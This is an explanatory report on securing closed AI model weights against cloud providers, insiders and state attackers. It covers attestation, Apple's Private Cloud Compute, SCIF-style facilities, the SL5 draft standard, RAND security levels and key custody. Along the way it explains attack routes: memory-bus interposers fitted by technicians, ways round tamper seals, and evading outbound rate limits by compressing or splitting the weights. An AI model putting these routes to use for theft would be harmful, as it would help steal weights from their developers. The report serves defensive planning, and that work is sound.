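| Google's registry | Google | Google lists this processor as its own | One web request | Available on Google Cloud, and Flashbots uses it |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner, or a company acting for it | The named owner claims this processor | One more certificate to check | Draft standard and a first tool |
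| TEE Anchor | The organisation that runs the server | That organisation claims this processor | About 5 milliseconds | Prototype |
| Proof of Cloud | The provider certifies the TPM, and Intel's software signs the report | The report and the provider's TPM belong to one machine, if nobody can forge the report | About 0.6 seconds | Prototype on Google Cloud |

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple checks much more than ownership. Its Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, handles requests that need a larger AI model than an iPhone or other Apple device can run. At first it ran only on servers with Apple chips in Apple's own data centres.

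Apple said at the launch that it lists each server's components and photographs them in high resolution during manufacture. It then seals the case and turns on a tamper switch. Staff inspect the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process. The server gets a certificate only after this inspection, and users' devices won't send data to a server without one.

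Apple also publishes the software that runs on these servers, and a device encrypts its request only for servers whose software is in a public log. Outsiders look for mistakes in the software. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher called Drinor won $150,000 for finding a flaw that could let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

Apple calls its third protection non-targetability. Requests pass through a relay that hides the user's network address, and they carry no information that identifies the user. Someone who had tampered with one server therefore couldn't steer a particular person's requests to it. If that server were one of 10,000 and requests were spread evenly, the attacker would see about one request in 10,000.

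In June 2026 Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute, which had run only in Apple's own data centers, would also run on Google Cloud. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists the hardware as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that Apple's core requirements, including non-targetability, haven't changed. But the next month Apple introduced a prompt that asks users for permission before their data is sent to Google Cloud, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026).

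Apple is the provider in its own data centres, so users depend on it to inspect its machines honestly. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) records that Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over how it sets up the servers, for the year to April 2026. However, *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) states that Apple's approach doesn't let outsiders verify the hardware independently.

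On Google Cloud, Apple is in much the same position as an AI developer that rents servers. Carroll, the editor of Converge Digest, reports that Apple keeps hardware inventories that it can verify cryptographically. If Apple alone decides which machines go into the inventory, Google can't add a machine from a workshop. But Apple can't tell from the inventory whether someone has fitted a recorder to a server already on it.

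Non-targetability also does very little to protect model weights. A user's request goes to one server, but every group of servers that runs the model needs a full copy of the weights. To steal the weights, a thief can tamper with any group and wait for the model to load.

### When the provider is the attacker

All these methods work well against a stranger posing as a cloud company. The criminals with the garage server can't persuade Google to list their processor. The methods also make theft harder for a provider's own junior staff. If a technician and an administrator can't change the list, they have to attack a server inside the data centre, in view of the cameras, rather than one they bought themselves.

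A team with executive backing doesn't have this problem, because the provider decides what goes on the list. It could register a server in its own workshop or remove a listed server from the data centre. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a removed server would keep passing the check until its certificate expired or the provider updated its records, and the provider would have no reason to update them. Google's registry wouldn't reveal the move either, because its date shows only when Google last provisioned the certificates.

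The team might not need to lie, because it could fit a recorder to a listed server without moving it. The certificate would still be true, since the provider owns the processor and the processor is in the provider's data centre.

*Proof of Cloud* explicitly treats the data centre as a neutral party that both sides can trust, and relies on the provider's reputation to deter an attack. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines.

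A government could also order the provider to help. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* mentions national security letters, which are US government demands for records that usually bar the provider from telling the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The review overstates their power, because the law limits them to certain kinds of records, which don't include the contents of a server's memory. But if a government could secretly demand physical access, the provider's certificates would look the same after that access as before.

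A developer can protect its data better by keeping its own list of processors. It could record each processor's identifier when the hardware is installed and have its key service refuse all others, including those in any spare server in the provider's workshop.

Such a list needs continual updating because hardware fails. If a developer used 10,000 servers and 3% of them needed a new processor each year, it would have to approve about six processors a week. A dishonest provider could use any of these replacements to bring in a machine it had prepared, unless someone independent inspected the machine first.

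### Independent witnesses

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the research paper, is trying to provide such people. Its members, which include companies that run blockchain networks on protected processors, keep a registry that links processors to their locations. zkVerify (2025), a member, writes that several members check and sign every entry, so no single group can change the registry. According to *TEE Anchor*, adding a machine takes a majority vote and costly evidence, such as a visit by a member or a tamper-evident radio tag.

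The Ritual engineer's review found that only the first of three planned levels was working. At that level, people inspect the hardware in person. The later levels would add evidence from TPMs and continuous monitoring. The engineer doubts that in-person inspections can scale, since a witness has to verify each processor.

A leading AI developer may find it harder to get into a data center than to pay for the visits. At 15 minutes a server, inspecting 10,000 servers would take 2,500 hours. That is more than a year's work for one person, but it would cost very little compared with the hardware. To get in, the developer would have to negotiate an exception to terms like AWS's ban on customer access. A developer that rents a whole site could probably get better terms than an ordinary customer.

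A witness can also miss tampering. Someone who opened the case and looked under the memory modules might well find an interposer, but they wouldn't see that someone had rewritten the contents of the small chip on a memory module, as in BadRAM. They can also report only what was there on the day. De Meulemeester and colleagues' DDRop device takes a few minutes to fit, so attackers could wait until the witness had left to install it.

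### Cages and seals

A customer could instead try to keep the provider's staff away from the servers between visits. Companies that own their servers often rent space for them in a locked cage in someone else's data centre. A customer that did this could choose the locks, install its own cameras and employ its own repair staff. The landlord would supply power, cooling and a network connection, but its technicians would have no repair tickets for these servers and so no routine excuse to open them.

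Landlords usually keep some way into a cage in case of fire, and an intruder can cut through the wire mesh. But cameras would record anyone who entered and send the footage to the developer, so the landlord couldn't secretly delete it. After an unexplained visit, the developer could stop releasing cryptographic keys to all the servers in the cage.

The developer would have to buy the hardware and hire people at every site, which gives up much of the convenience of a cloud. It also couldn't use any chip that a provider rents out but won't sell. Its own technicians would have physical access, so it would have to worry about them. This seems reasonable for a developer that mainly fears its provider, but a small company with few security staff might become easier to steal from.

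Tamper-evident seals are much cheaper. For servers outside the big clouds, *Proof of Cloud* suggests combining attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and records of intrusions. But Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied more than 200 kinds of ordinary seals and found quick, low-tech ways to defeat them. A seal with a random pattern is harder to copy. For example, the developer could cover the screws with glitter varnish and photograph each one.

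Someone other than the provider has to compare the seals with the photographs, and repairs would keep breaking the seals. The developer could avoid this by banning repairs. A failed server would stay switched off and sealed until the developer's own inspector came to remove it. If 3% of the 10,000 servers failed each year and the inspector came only once, about 300 would be out of use by the end of the first year. A developer could probably manage without them.

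A developer that combined its own list of processors, inspections at installation, good seals and its own cameras would make it hard for a provider to fit a recorder without leaving evidence. But seals only reveal a break-in afterwards, so if the inspector comes once a month, a team could have almost a month to record what it needs, and the developer can't take back a copy of the weights.

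## What specially built secure facilities add

The US government keeps its most sensitive intelligence in rooms called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities) to prevent break-ins rather than discover them later. Some security specialists want AI developers to run their most capable models in data centres built to similar rules.

### Rooms built for classified work

The rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which took effect in 2010, and from its technical standards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main ones as the basis for its own draft standard. A SCIF's walls, floor and ceiling have to form a continuous barrier, even where air ducts and power cables pass through. The barrier also has to muffle sound so that nobody outside can overhear a conversation.

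Sensors cover every way in, and motion detectors cover the inside. Guards have 15 minutes to respond to an alarm if staff have locked the secrets in approved containers, and five if the secrets are in the open. A server can't run inside a safe, so a data centre would need the five-minute response. An intruder might still have time to fit a device like DDRop, which takes only minutes, but would then have to get out past guards who knew which room to search.

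Cables that carry unencrypted traffic out of the room have to run through a protected distribution system, which is hardened conduit with alarms to detect anyone trying to reach the wires.

The government also worries about signals that leak out without a cable. Changing currents in a computer's wiring produce weak radio waves, and someone with a good receiver can sometimes use them to work out what the computer is doing. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that he could reproduce the picture on a computer screen from a distance with a modified television. The US government calls both this problem and the defences against it TEMPEST. Builders shield the room with metal, condition its power supply so that signals can't escape along the mains, and keep wireless devices out.

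Shielding mainly defends against people outside the building, but it would also hinder a dishonest technician. A recorder hidden in a server couldn't send its data out by radio, so someone would have to come back for it.

Staff need a security clearance. Government investigators look into each applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past, and may interview people who know them. Everyone else needs an escort. Other governments have similar rules. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, tells departments to log every visitor to a Top Secret area who isn't on the list for unescorted access, and to have someone on that list accompany them.

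The most dangerous jobs require two authorised people to be present, not just one person with a clearance. The US military has long used this two-person rule for nuclear weapons. In 2013, after Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, copied large numbers of secret documents, the agency's director said it would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators.

### What commercial standards leave out

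Commercial data centres also have guards, cameras and locked doors, but auditors check them against standards written with more ordinary attackers in mind. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), compares common standards, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a site that trains advanced AI models. FAI considers the standards effective for ordinary data centres, but outside classified sites they rarely recommend enough protection against electromagnetic leakage.

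The standards also give too little attention to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training so they can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is a complete, portable set of weights. And the standards assume that security equipment can inspect traffic inside the data centre, but the very fast links between accelerators have no point where it can do this.

FAI studied sites where a single company owns everything and is the only user, so its list of gaps doesn't include the problem of a customer who distrusts the provider.

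NIST, the US standards agency, has started to write guidance for AI data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft released for comment in July as SP 800-239, divides the computing environment into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and analyses the threats to them. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. Because the draft uses "AI data center" to mean only the computing environment, a provider could follow NIST's finished guidance on "AI data center" security without changing who can open a server.

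*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. IAPS concludes that the AI data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It is particularly worried about attackers who work out a chip's encryption keys by measuring its electromagnetic emissions or power use, because AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this and its secret designs make it hard for outsiders to test. It adds that foreign governments frequently break into even high-security government systems, so copying the government's rules wouldn't guarantee safety.

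### The SL5 draft's rules for reaching a server

Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group. About 100 people take part in the group's technical work, including security engineers from leading AI developers. SL5 is RAND's highest security level. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

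The draft requires all hardware on the protected network to be in Red Zones, which follow the parts of ICD 705 that suit the threat. Red Zones can't have windows unless a safety code requires them. Systems that directly handle model weights sit inside Red Zones in isolated networks called Weight Enclaves, where only approved and signed software can run.

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A SenL-4 employee or a visiting repair engineer needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the site must log everything the visitor does. Everyone enters and leaves through a mantrap, a small space between two doors that can't both be open, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague.

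These rules would make it much harder for a technician to plant a recorder during a repair, because an escort would be watching closely while the rack was open. But the escort has to know what to look for. An interposer under a memory module could pass for an ordinary part, and an escort who has never seen one might not recognize it as it was being installed.

Racks in a Weight Enclave need their own shielding of 100 decibels for frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which cuts a signal's power to one ten-billionth. Radio signals in open space weaken with the square of the distance, so someone a metre from the shielded rack would receive about as strong a signal as someone 100 kilometres from an unshielded one. The draft leaves open whether every site needs this much shielding.

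| | Commercial cloud site | Room built to ICD 705 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unescorted entry | Staff with an approved request | People with a government clearance | People at the top private level, with two always present |
| Electromagnetic leakage | Rarely controlled | TEMPEST measures for the room | TEMPEST measures for the room, plus shielded racks for weights |
| Cables leaving the room | No special conduit | Alarmed conduit for unencrypted traffic | Alarmed conduit for all Weight Enclave traffic, even if encrypted |
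| Limit on outbound data | None | None | Built into the hardware |
| Who approves the site | Commercial auditors | The government | The organisation's own security chief or site manager |

The draft also requires tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the accelerator's arithmetic circuits and memory. Each organisation can choose its own method, which might be sensors that detect an attack and circuits that then erase the data.

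Developers can't buy an accelerator that does all this. In its June update, the SL5 Task Force's draft *Security Architecture Overview* still notes that the threat models of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks. The task force also objects that Nvidia's Blackwell relies on the host processor's TEE to isolate its memory and check its code. This reliance is the weakness that made the borrowed GPU reports in TEE.fail possible. The task force wants accelerators that can block the host's access on their own, and it names Huawei's Ascend-CC as a promising design. Chips take years to develop, so developers would have to persuade manufacturers to build such accelerators long before they needed them.

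### A limit on how fast data can leave

A thief who controls the software doesn't need to enter the building if the weights can leave over the network. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware that limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, but it depends on the weights being far larger than the model's answers.

If a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and an outbound link carries one million bits per second, a thief using the whole link would need 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to send the weights. A thief who used only a tenth of the link, to hide among normal traffic, would need about two and a half years.

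The same link is fast enough for useful work. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so the link could carry about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for around 600 people receiving 50 tokens per second each. That would be far too little for a public chatbot with millions of users, but the draft is mainly meant for developers that use their best models for their own research.

Thieves could partly get around the limit. If they compressed the weights from 16 bits each to four, which often makes a model only slightly worse, they could finish in about 23 days. If ten sites ran the same model, accomplices could send a tenth of the uncompressed file from each and finish in just over nine days. The limit does little to protect small models, since the 16 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 8B would be out in about 36 hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a large model,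 and they haven't yet proposed a figure for the limit.

The limit can't protect a key, because a 256-bit key would pass through the same link in about a quarter of a millisecond. If the provider already had the encrypted weights file in its ordinary cloud storage, it could then decrypt the weights. The encrypted file therefore has to stay behind the limit too.

A cap on the network also doesn't stop someone from carrying hardware out of the facility. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. Under the draft, people would routinely carry drives out, because any transfer between sites that is too big for the link has to go on encrypted drives. Guards would have to distinguish an approved drive from an extra copy, and the keys to the approved drives would themselves become valuable.

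Cleared staff have carried large amounts of data out of secure sites. When US agents arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, in 2016, they found about 50 terabytes of data and many paper documents at his home and in his car. Not all of it was secret, but he had been taking material home for about twenty years. Sending 50 terabytes over a link limited to a million bits per second would take more than twelve years.

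### RAND's design for running finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a more specialised building for running trained models. RAND intends it to meet SL5 as well.

The design splits the system into strictly separated partitions, so that breaking into one doesn't give an attacker the weights in another. It uses data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. A simple one is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. If prompts came in through a diode, an attacker who broke in through it couldn't use it to get anything out.

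A model has to return its answers, so some link has to lead outwards. RAND wants mathematical proof that the rules for exchanging data between partitions work as intended. It also wants engineers to design the most sensitive parts for this one purpose, down to the circuits, with as few features as possible, because each extra feature can add mistakes for an attacker to exploit and makes the proofs harder.

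RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access among the drawbacks of such a building. A developer that updates its serving software every week couldn't use one, and failed hardware might have to wait for repair. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and trials, and doesn't expect it to suit most customers.

RAND says that companies could build these data centres today with proven technology. This seems to conflict with the SL5 draft, which calls for accelerators that nobody sells yet. The narrower purpose of RAND's data centres may explain some of the difference, because a site that runs fixed software and admits very few people can manage with less protection inside each chip. But RAND also urges organisations to begin detailed design and build prototypes, so its claim is an engineering judgement that nobody has yet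 tested with a working site.

The diodes and proofs deal with data that travels through the system's intended links. If a technician attaches a recorder to the memory bus and later carries the recorder away, the data never passes through a diode. The design depends on keeping people away from the machines to prevent this.

### Enclosures that erase their secrets

A server could also protect itself by erasing its secrets when someone opened it. Banks have for decades used small devices that do this, called hardware security modules (HSMs). An HSM holds cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them. In the strongest kind, a mesh of very fine conductors, usually set in resin, surrounds the circuit board. Drilling through the resin breaks a conductor or joins two together. A battery-powered circuit detects the change and erases the module's master key before the drill reaches it. Other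 sensors guard against the extreme cold used in a cold-boot attack.

Engineers call this a tamper-responding enclosure, as opposed to a tamper-evident one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both for AI accelerators, but for a different purpose: letting a developer prove to a regulator or another country what it has used its chips for. Tamper evidence is enough to catch cheating, but not to keep model weights secret, because it only reveals a break-in afterwards.

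*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a newer type of enclosure, whose electronics measure the enclosure itself and compute a key from the result. Cutting into the enclosure changes the measurements, so the device computes a different key and can't decrypt its data. This protects the device even if a thief tampers with it while it has no power.

Putting an AI server in such an enclosure is much harder. An HSM on a plug-in card typically uses a few tens of watts, so its heat can escape through a sealed case. A single H100 uses up to 700 watts, and a rack of 72 newer GPUs can use more than 100,000 watts. Moving air or liquid has to carry this heat out, so the enclosure needs openings or pipes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies cooling and the fast links between chips as the main difficulties, because both have to pass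 through the enclosure wall.

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) describes a protected accelerator system designed on the assumption that data centre staff might be hostile. The accelerators and their security controller share one server, but someone could still read the unencrypted traffic between them with a PCIe analyser, so the paper says the whole system needs physical protection. It suggests measures such as locked racks, which only help if the hostile staff don't have the keys. Blackwell encrypts both PCIe and NVLink, so an enclosure could now be smaller. It would have to surround the accelerators, the host processor and the memory modules, and the cables outside it would carry only ciphertext.

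The enclosure also has more to erase than an HSM, which only has to wipe a short key. An H100 would need about 24 milliseconds to overwrite its 80 gigabytes of memory at full speed, which is probably fast enough if the attacker hasn't already stopped the chip. Cutting the power is less certain to work because of the risk of a cold-boot attack. A GPU that encrypted its memory would only have to erase the key.

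Repairs are a bigger problem than heat. A technician replacing a failed part must either trigger the alarm or have a way to turn it off, which a dishonest provider could also use. Banning repairs, as with sealed servers, would avoid this, and Petrie and Aarne also suggest tolerating some failed hardware. If repairs are unavoidable, opening the enclosure could erase its key, and the server couldn't load the weights again until the developer's own inspector had checked it and closed it up.

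False alarms could get expensive. If 10,000 enclosures each had one false alarm per century, there would still be about 100 a year. A false alarm that only erased the weights wouldn't matter much, because the developer could load them again after an inspection. But Petrie and Aarne also want an enclosure that can permanently disable the accelerator. At $30,000 per accelerator, 100 false alarms would cost $3 million a year.

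Even a perfect enclosure protects only against people who try to open it. In 2001 two researchers at Cambridge, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, showed how to get secret keys out of a leading IBM security module without tampering with its casing, by giving it a sequence of permitted commands.

An enclosure around a single server looks possible, and it would protect against a provider's own staff better than any other feature of a specially built facility. But nobody appears to sell one for current AI accelerators. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts about what the field should work on. The group ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth.

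### The people who still have access

Without such an enclosure, someone at a secure site can always reach readable data or the hardware that protects it. The rules can limit the size of that group and require its members to be investigated and observed, but the site can't run without these people.

The two-person rule works well against one dishonest employee. Suppose 50 people have top clearance and two of them work for a thief. A computer that picks each pair at random will put those two together about once in 1,225 shifts. But if the thief is the manager who draws up the roster, he can pair them on any shift. The rule is also weaker when people choose their own accomplices. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who spied for the Soviet Union until 1985, recruited his brother, his son and a close friend. Two of the three held clearances while they were spying in the Navy.

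Private companies find it harder than governments to choose trustworthy people. Under the SL5 draft, staff fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance form. The company also interviews people at the top two levels and their referees. It checks those at the top again every 13 months. But a company can use only sources that are legally open to it, and state laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can ever be good enough for SL5.

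The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated its draft of *Personnel Screening* on 4 June but still hasn't settled how to vet people who enter Weight Enclaves unescorted. The new wording offers two options. In the first, the government investigates and decides, which would give the most assurance but might need a new law. The second is a private system that a company can use without the government's help. The task force says vetting for the top levels is still a subject of research.

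Government clearances fail too, as Martin and Walker show. A clearance makes it harder for a foreign intelligence service to place or recruit someone, but it doesn't prove that the holder is honest.

None of this stops a team with executive backing if the same executives run the site. The draft lets an organisation's chief security officer or site manager certify that a site meets the rules, whereas a SCIF needs government approval. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. For a developer that fears its cloud provider, it fairly clearly does not if the provider owns the building, employs both people in every pair and certifies itself, because the people the developer is worried about already work inside the facility.

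The protection depends heavily on who runs the site. A developer that owns it and employs the staff has only its own employees to worry about. The draft requires two authorised people to open a server, but they can have the same employer. A developer that rents could insist that one of the two be its own employee, though it would have to put this in its contract. The provider's staff could then do their work, but they couldn't open a server without a witness from outside the provider.

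### What it would cost and whether anyone has done it

No one appears to have published a price for an AI data centre built to these rules. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept an extra 1 to 2% for protective hardware in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% if their leaders were strongly in favour. For a $30,000 accelerator, that is between $300 and $6,000. The real cost could be higher than developers would accept.

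The rules would also slow a developer's work, because programmers couldn't experiment freely on the systems that hold the weights, where all code must first be tested and signed. Training one model across several sites might become impossible if each site's outbound link is slow and large transfers have to travel on physical drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sending drives between the sites once a day could get around this. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND paper on protecting the ideas behind AI models, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues warn that keeping those ideas from the most capable states could mean restricting staff's travel, remote work and communication.

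No AI data centre appears to meet the SL5 draft. The draft's goal is for developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The date looks optimistic for the chips because they take so long to design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also says that securing weights against the most capable states could take many years.

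Commercial companies already run clouds for classified work. AWS opened one for US intelligence agencies in 2014, and in 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for the same customers. These examples show that a cloud company can run an AI model under government security rules, with cleared staff. But ICD 705 was written for rooms where people read classified material, and it doesn't require tamper-resistant accelerators or a limit on outbound data.

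A secure site also protects only the copies of the weights inside it. In an earlier talk, Thiergart said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops. Someone who found or stole one of those laptops could get the model, even if the developer had spent years building a shielded data centre.

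## What this means for hosting model weights

This section covers closed models, whose developers sell access and keep the weights secret. A developer can forbid researchers to keep a model on their laptops, but a model in use has to be in a data centre. The developer can still choose who owns the building, how many sites hold a copy, and who may open the racks.

Discussions of this choice usually refer to the security levels SL1 to SL5, which RAND (2024) introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI developers. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked the experts how likely each was to work for attackers of different strengths.

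### What RAND asks for at each level

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the skill and resources behind an operation. Each security level should stop the class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Access to the site | Weights in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A standard cloud data centre | No special protection |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Guards, authorised entry and a visitor log, which a standard cloud data centre satisfies | No special protection |
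| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Machines not shared with other organisations, two locked doors or checkpoints, and regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | At least a separate room, with no phones or laptops, where no one person or pair can enter without further approval | Confidential computing that resists physical attack |
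| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states put first | Armed guards, constant supervision, and frequent inspections for drill holes and replaced cables | A completely isolated network, or a tamper-proof module that never releases the weights |

SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer can therefore meet SL2 in an ordinary cloud region without any defence against the provider's technicians.

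It is less clear whether a cloud region can meet SL3. RAND allows cloud storage on a network reserved for sensitive data, and gives AWS's government cloud as an example. But it wants the developer or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, to guard the site, and it bars outside services from accessing the weights. A provider that runs both the building and the hypervisor seems to break at least the spirit of those rules. For SL4, RAND suspects a standard cloud service won't be secure enough, though a more specialised one might be.

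Turning on confidential computing in a rented server isn't enough for SL4. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs had no protection against physical attack, and Nvidia still excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model.

### How attackers reach the hardware

Seven of the 38 routes involve unauthorised physical access, from talking one's way past a guard to a military takeover. RAND gives real examples of such access. People posing as night cleaners installed keyloggers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London to record what staff typed. Robbers overpowered a guard at a Chicago data centre and took servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

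RAND thinks physical access usually gives an intruder useful information even when the data is encrypted, because the intruder can leave something behind and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data.

A provider's own staff don't need to break in. RAND covers them mainly under suppliers and human spies. A spy who recruits a technician can lie about who wants the help and why. The technician might believe a device is a product being tested, or that it will help a campaign for openness in AI. Background checks would probably miss someone who doesn't know they are working for a thief.

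The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access, suppliers and human spies. They also agreed less about the strongest attackers than about weaker ones. RAND's levels are therefore least certain for the threats that matter most to a developer who distrusts its host.

RAND also mostly assumes that a state attacker is foreign and working in secret. It warns that developers will find weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations at home. Ordering a provider to open a server is one example of using that power.

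### Four places to run the model

A developer that wants to run a large closed model on Nvidia GPUs could use an ordinary cloud region, the same region with confidential computing, its own servers in a locked cage, or a purpose-built site. The provider would run the purpose-built site under rules like those in the SL5 draft, and one person in every pair at the racks would work for the developer.

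The table estimates each operator's chance of getting the weights and of getting caught. These estimates are inferences from the published attacks and the companies' descriptions of their controls, because nobody appears to have tested these arrangements against each other.

| Arrangement | Technician alone | Administrator alone | Technician and administrator together | Team with executive backing |
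|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud region | Unlikely to succeed, and cameras or searches may catch them | Easy on a conventional server, though logs may show it. Very hard on a design like Nitro | Likely to succeed, with some risk from cameras and logs | Very likely to succeed, and the developer would probably never know |
| Region with confidential computing | Very unlikely to succeed | Needs an unpatched flaw, and may leave little trace | Could succeed with a device on the memory bus, with some risk from cameras | Likely to succeed, and the developer would probably never know |
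| Developer's own cage | Has to break in on camera | Has no login to the servers | Gains little by working together | Could succeed, but would probably leave evidence |
| Purpose-built site | Very unlikely to succeed unnoticed | Can't quickly send out the weights, but might send a key | Has to get a device past the developer's witness | Could succeed by deceiving or recruiting the witness |

In an ordinary region, an administrator on a conventional server can copy the weights from accelerator memory. At the speed Jain and colleagues measured, copying a terabyte would take about 16 minutes, or less from several GPUs at once. Any limit the developer has set on how fast data can leave its own virtual machines wouldn't help, because the administrator works underneath them and can save the copy elsewhere in the data centre. A Nitro-like design removes the command for copying memory, but a team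 with executive backing could still get around this by approving new system software or attaching a recorder.

Confidential computing largely removes the threat from an administrator acting alone, and on recent GPUs it slows the model by only a few per cent. That makes it the best trade-off of the four options for most developers. A technician and an administrator could still use a device like DDRop together, but a list of approved processors would force them to do it inside the data centre. A team with executive backing could get around the list.

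These judgements assume Nvidia GPUs and would be less certain for accelerators that the provider designs itself.

A cage moves most of the risk from the landlord's staff to the developer's own. Using confidential computing inside the cage probably gives better protection than either measure alone. The published attacks on DDR5 servers required both a device on the memory bus and control of the host's software, and a landlord controls only the building. The landlord's staff would have to break into the cage, fit the device and take over the software. That would normally mean restarting the server, and the developer would see it go offline.

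A purpose-built site would be even harder to attack, but none appears to exist yet for commercial AI models, so most developers have to choose among the other three options.

### Encrypted files, extra copies and keys

RAND asks developers to encrypt stored weights with at least a 128-bit key at SL1 and a 256-bit key at SL2. The longer key is far harder to guess, but neither protects the weights from someone who reads them after the server has decrypted them.

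Each additional site gives attackers another building, another set of staff and another copy of the weights to target. If each site independently has a 1% chance per year of an insider stealing the weights, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 5% with five sites and 26% with 30. The 1% is made up, but the risk would grow in much the same way from any small starting figure.

Closing sites protects against local technicians more than against a team backed by a provider's executives. A technician can steal only from a site where they work, so fewer sites means fewer possible thieves. The team can pick any of the provider's sites, so going from 20 sites to five with the same provider hardly affects it. Leaving one of three providers reduces this second risk, because one fewer company could attempt the theft.

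Stray copies of model weights can be riskier than official ones. RAND cites Uber, where attackers took user data from backups in a less secure environment. At SL3, RAND recommends keeping weights in a small number of centrally managed places and having several people, including a senior executive, approve each new full copy. This has a commercial cost, because customers may want a model to run in their own country, and a developer with few sites may have to refuse them or give them slower answers.

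Shorter key lifetimes offer limited protection against a provider. Suppose the developer encrypts the weights with a new key every month and deletes the old file. A criminal who steals last month's key but didn't copy the file before it was deleted gets nothing. The provider, however, could have kept a copy, which the old key would still open. That copy contains the same weights as the new file, so changing the key protects only later versions of the model.

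Limiting how long a server has permission to receive the key is more useful. If the developer approved each server for one week at a time, a server that someone had taken to a workshop would lose its approval within a week. This works only if the developer checks the server's location before renewing the approval. The developer could also limit how often a server may load the weights, so that an attacker who needs many recordings can't keep restarting it.

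Separate key custody means that the provider doesn't control the key service. RAND gives an example of the risk of depending on a provider's keys. In 2023, attackers obtained a Microsoft key, used it to forge login tokens, and got into the email accounts of dozens of organisations. A provider that doesn't hold the key has to trick the developer's own key service into releasing it.

A developer that holds the decryption keys itself has a chance to notice theft, because it can match each key it releases to a server that then starts answering users. A machine that collects a key but never serves users should stand out, although a careful thief would use one that does serve them. On an ordinary server, holding the keys separately achieves much less, because the provider can wait until the weights are legitimately loaded and copy them once they are decrypted.

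Hosting also becomes less reliable, because servers that restart while the key service is down can't load the model. At SL5, RAND recommends having no way to recover a lost key, so the developer would need another secure copy of the weights encrypted under a different key.

### What developers promise

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and revised it three more times by the end of May. Before the rewrite, the policy tied Anthropic's own development to safeguards that would keep risk acceptably low. The February version (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

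Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for its own models. It also promises to do ambitious security research before AI can greatly speed up AI development, aiming to withstand the world's best-resourced attackers. It said in April that it had started this research.

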